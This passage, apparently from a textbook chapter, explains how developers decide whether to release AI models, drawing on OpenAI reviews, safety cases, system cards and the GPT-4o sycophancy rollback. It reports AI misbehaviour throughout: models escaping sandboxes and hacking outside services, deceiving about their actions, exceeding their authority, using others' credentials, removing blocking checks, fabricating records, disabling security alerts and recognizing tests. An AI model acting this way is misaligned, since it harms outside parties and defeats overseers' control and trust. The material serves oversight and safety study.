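| New red-team failures per hour | 1.5 | 0.8 |
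| Solves a calculation with several steps (500 cases) | 71% | 64% |

The first four rows look good, although wrong contradictions increased by only one case, which could be chance. The last row shows a regression of 7 points. With 500 cases per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is at most about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the regression.

The team tests the checkpoint it saved between SFT and DPO. It also scores 64%, so the loss happened during SFT. The team then checks which prompts the threshold removed in the third step. The threshold had kept 15,200 of the 16,000 ordinary prompts, but only 1,200 of the 4,000 that needed long calculations. The share of long calculations among the selected answers had therefore fallen from 20% to 7%. Meta's strict filter for programming answers had the same effect.

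To test this explanation, the team repeats the SFT stage with worked solutions restored for the missing prompts, and the score returns to 70%. For the fifth round, the team will sample 40 answers to each long calculation instead of 12, and will check the final figures with a calculator rather than rely on the reward model alone to choose an answer. If every long calculation had the same chance of an acceptable answer, 40 attempts would raise the share with at least one from 30% to about 70%. Some calculations are much harder than others, so the real share will be lower, and people will correct solutions to some of the calculations that still have no acceptable answer. The third round's checkpoint still solves more of these problems than the new model, so it will write the answers until the new model recovers.

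The fifth round also begins with 32 new red-team failures. In several, the user attaches a forged price list, an attack nobody had tried while the model still gave in to a simple objection.

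## Deciding whether a model may advance

After repeating the SFT stage, the team in the worked example has a checkpoint that resists false figures better than its predecessor but still accepts forged price lists. Someone now has to decide what to do with it. The team could:

- keep training, if failures are becoming rarer and nobody depends on the model yet
- repair the fault by adding a family of cases with forged price lists
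- restrict the model to writing drafts that an employee approves
- add a safeguard outside the model, such as a program that recalculates every invoice from the shop's own price list
- withhold the model, if the remaining risk is too high

The team can also combine these. The recalculating program would keep a forged list from changing the total even if the model accepted it, but it wouldn't stop the model from emailing a customer's address to a stranger.

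Whether a model may advance depends on both how often it fails and how much damage a failure could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) therefore ties safeguards to capability. It requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

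An uncertain result can be enough to restrict a model. In August 2026, OpenAI's early tests of its upcoming model Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model at this level could find unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Without waiting for a final verdict, OpenAI paused all work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also planned to have government agencies and independent organizations test the model before release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported later that month that the company was rewriting the framework.

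### Reviews between three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages for a model. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organizations outside the company can use it. A model must pass a safety review before each advance. Reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards, and ask whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

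OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During training, it can't yet count on the model's alignment (how reliably the model acts as its developers intend), so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Its most advanced models train without live internet access, isolated by virtual machines and network barriers. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out, so that engineers can find the gaps first.

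Employees can't do much practical work with a model that is sealed off this way. In internal deployment, they may give it access to the wider internet and the company's code and Slack messages, according to ITHome, a Chinese news site. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, real-time monitoring and limits built into the surrounding system. The invoice assistant could pass a research review while it has no email account, then fail the next review with the same test scores because it is about to get one.

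Some of these rules came from a lapse in containment. On September 20, 2026, a research model in training used a faulty network setting to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on October 1. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

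OpenAI also built a control that can stop a workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, though deciding to give the order may take much longer. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described company targets that allowed 30 minutes to raise an alert after a concern surfaced. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity.

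### Safety cases

A review needs more than test scores. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using them for decisions to develop an AI system as well as to deploy one.

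For the invoice assistant, the main claim might be that no customer will pay a wrong total because of a forged document. The team could argue that a separate program recalculates every total from the shop's own price list, and offer as evidence 1,000 test invoices on which the program caught every wrong price. A reviewer might ask where the program gets the number of items. If it comes from the customer's email, a customer could forge the quantity instead of the price, so the argument would not support the claim even though the test scores were correct.

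On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior.

Its guidelines start with training. Developers should review the training data by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders so that RL doesn't reward cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because RL could then teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning, making the model harder to monitor. Developers should also track whether the model recognizes tests, set thresholds for stopping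 the run, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

Other guidelines listed in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* call for approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, along with written dissents in which staff imagine how the run could go wrong. He would also require approval from the board and members of the technical staff, so that more people could veto a run. He also wants prevented or abandoned attempts at misbehavior to count as incidents. This would make the incident record more informative, because a failed escape attempt reveals as much about a model's alignment as a successful one.

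The September guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. A good safety case for a training run therefore doesn't show that the resulting model is safe to release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Reviewers may also have to choose between conflicting pieces of evidence. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

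The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users can prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy.

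Before the release, three kinds of evidence were available:

- Offline tests, which use prepared prompts instead of live users, generally looked good, including those for behavior.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares the results, users seemed to like it.
- Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

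None of OpenAI's release tests for the update measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but a flattering model harms well-meaning users. OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, but released it because of the positive signals from users.

The A/B test was only partly independent of the training. The update had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests count the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well when developers count them, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers had only imprecise impressions, but they were judging something that the training had not directly rewarded.

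By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI reduced the problem that night without retraining by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It decided that problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Blocking launches on qualitative evidence will sometimes delay a harmless update because a tester disliked it, but a delay usually does far less harm than a faulty release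 to hundreds of millions of people.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted by thezvi that the model was more deceptive and was not always honest about which actions it had taken. She said it also exceeded its authority, proceeding without asking the user and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

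For GPT-6.1 Astra, reviewers had tests aimed at the faults in question and a previous model to compare it with, whereas for GPT-4o they had a vague warning from a few people and reassuring results from everything else. The decision was also easier commercially because users already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. OpenAI withheld one checkpoint but kept the pretrained base model, which it hopes to train with more RL and use for later versions.

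The public found out about GPT-4o's fault by using the model. Nobody outside the company had used GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell how much harm its cancellation prevented, or whether other models with similar faults passed the same tests.

### A system card as a record of decisions

Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's card for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 shows how the company weighed several regressions. The update replaced the default model for ChatGPT's free users. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, with its predecessor. The figures are percentages of answers that did not break OpenAI's content rules. Most of the prompts came from difficult real conversations, so the failure rates are much higher than in normal use.

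| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 82.7 | 76.5 | Extra protection for users who may be under 18 |
| Sexual content | 97.0 | 91.4 | A safeguard outside the model to keep graphic material from users |
| Self-harm, in simulated long conversations | 96.7 | 90.1 | Release, with continued monitoring |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 90.6 | None, because the change was not statistically significant |

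In the self-harm test, the share of bad answers rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway because an online trial had shown no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, and it promised to investigate why the two results differed. As with GPT-4o, the company gave more weight to results from live users than to the warning.

The trial's result may have been right, since the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But the trial may also have been too small. Suppose it covered 100,000 conversations, and one in 1,000 involved self-harm. Only 100 would be relevant. If the failure rate in those had tripled from 1% to 3%, the expected number of failures would have risen from one to three, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. The card's account of the trial omits its size and the failure rates.

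OpenAI ran the safety tests without outside safeguards to see how the models themselves behave. It used the lowest reasoning setting because most people use that one, so the safety scores may not hold for users who choose more reasoning. For dangerous capabilities, it used the highest setting to estimate the most the models could do. It classed the models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement.

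For one test set in the card, OpenAI took difficult jailbreaks from its internal red-teaming campaigns and had simulated attackers adapt them over several turns. The new models did about as well as recent ones, but OpenAI was still changing the test and treats the results as a rough indication. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in a test of known prompt injections planted in connected services, although GPT-Red had some success against GPT-5.6 with new injections.

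The card also corrects for a familiar bias toward longer answers, which can earn more points on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians. OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 2,894 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. That was still far above the earlier model's adjusted score of 38.4, so the improvement didn't come from length.

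Outsiders can try to jailbreak the released model or test it with their own medical questions, but they can't repeat the online trial, check which conversations OpenAI put in its benchmarks, or see which candidate models it rejected. The public has only OpenAI's word that the self-harm regression did not appear in real use.

### What a clean result leaves open

If an audit finds nothing, the model may be safe, the search may have been weak, or the model may have recognized the test. Suppose that before the audit there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain serious fault, and that the audit detects the fault, when it exists, half the time. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that the model has the fault after a clean result is

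$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7} \approx 0.18$$

A clean result from an audit that detects 90% of such faults would lower the chance of one to about 4%. But if the model recognizes half of those audits and behaves well in them, the detection rate falls to 45%, and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 19%.

More training cannot show which explanation is right. Training on an audit's findings can reduce the number of problems the next audit finds without removing the underlying fault, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and blackmail. Developers need different evidence, such as an audit of models with known faults, a search by people using new methods, or records of how the model behaves in use.

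OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company supplements its fixed tests with monitoring and audits. Monitoring training and internal use can catch failures that nobody thought to test for. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. During RL, the company counts suspected misbehavior at successive training steps and uses the counts to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

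Monitoring finds only the failures that monitors can detect in the tasks employees happen to give the model. To find rare failures, OpenAI gives audit agents a lot of computation. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records to replace lost ones.

A fixed safety test could still help developers choose between two checkpoints even if models recognize it as a test. In OpenAI's comparison of safety tests with real programming sessions, models with better test scores also tended to do better in the sessions.

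### Harm caused by testing

Testing can also harm people outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the models escaped from the company's isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

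Around the same time, OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. According to Transformer, the model was told to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

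Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such accidents resemble a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't on board. Some risks can cause harm before a model's public release, so a review just before release comes too late for them. Britain's AI Security Institute agrees in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development and that some practices for managing them have fallen behind.

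Test designers face a conflict between realism and containment. To learn whether a model would attack a real company, they want realistic tools and an internet connection, and to learn how much it could do, they may need to remove its guardrails. If they simulate the internet instead, the model can't harm anyone outside the test, but small inconsistencies in the simulation can reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI chose containment and barred live internet access from frontier training. Singh reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

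### Layers of protection

Developers respond to these uncertainties with several layers of protection. Help Net Security describes three that OpenAI uses: alignment makes harmful actions less likely, monitoring detects them, and security limits what a model can reach. OpenAI argues that if one layer fails, the others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alarm in time. The company had learned from the July incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

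A second layer adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose 4% of attacks succeed against the invoice assistant and a monitor misses 10% of bad actions. If the failures are unrelated, 0.4% of attacks get past both. But an email that gets past the assistant may also get past a monitor built from a similar model. If the monitor misses half of the attacks that succeed against the assistant, 2% of all attacks get through, five times as many. A simple program that compares totals would be less likely to fail in the same cases as the assistant.

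The layers also take money and time. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models. Moving research into more secure environments caused significant delays.

Some critics object to relying on outer safeguards when the model itself has a known fault. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for withdrawing its long-running model, but does not accept monitoring as a lasting solution for a model that repeatedly tries to get around its restrictions. He warns that developers who patch each new failure can leave the cause in place while the model gets better at escaping. His objection is strongest for a capable model that can avoid detection, and weaker for a model with limited access, where an outer safeguard can give developers time to repair the model properly.

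### Who checks the developer

In all of these cases, the company that wanted to release the model also designed most of the tests, interpreted the results and made the decision. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, argues that companies too often put profit ahead of public safety, and that outside researchers usually get involved only after something has gone wrong. It calls for a hazard scale set by the government with required safeguards at each level, independent examiners working inside the companies, and penalties for companies that hide known risks.

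In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements on November 16, 2026, to give four outside organizations access: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run, and Transluce will examine the quality of the alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training.

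Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators the same access as employees, but they have less. The projects are short pilots, and the assessors can't read Slack and can speak only to certain staff. METR's task is narrower than the one it proposed. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may describe how the removals affect its conclusions. None of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. They had left in a dispute over sharing information with outside evaluators, so they have direct knowledge of the issue but also a grievance against the company.

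Even with limited access, evaluators can produce evidence that a developer lacks, as METR and Redwood did when they found vulnerabilities. But OpenAI still decides what to do with the findings, so the decision isn't independent.

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further in a proposal that InfoCom, a Greek news site, reported on December 1. They want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which is

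$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Here the loss is the average next-token loss, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. A loss of 0.341, as in the earlier three-token example, gives a perplexity of 1.41. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its own models over time, but it calculated them on its internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
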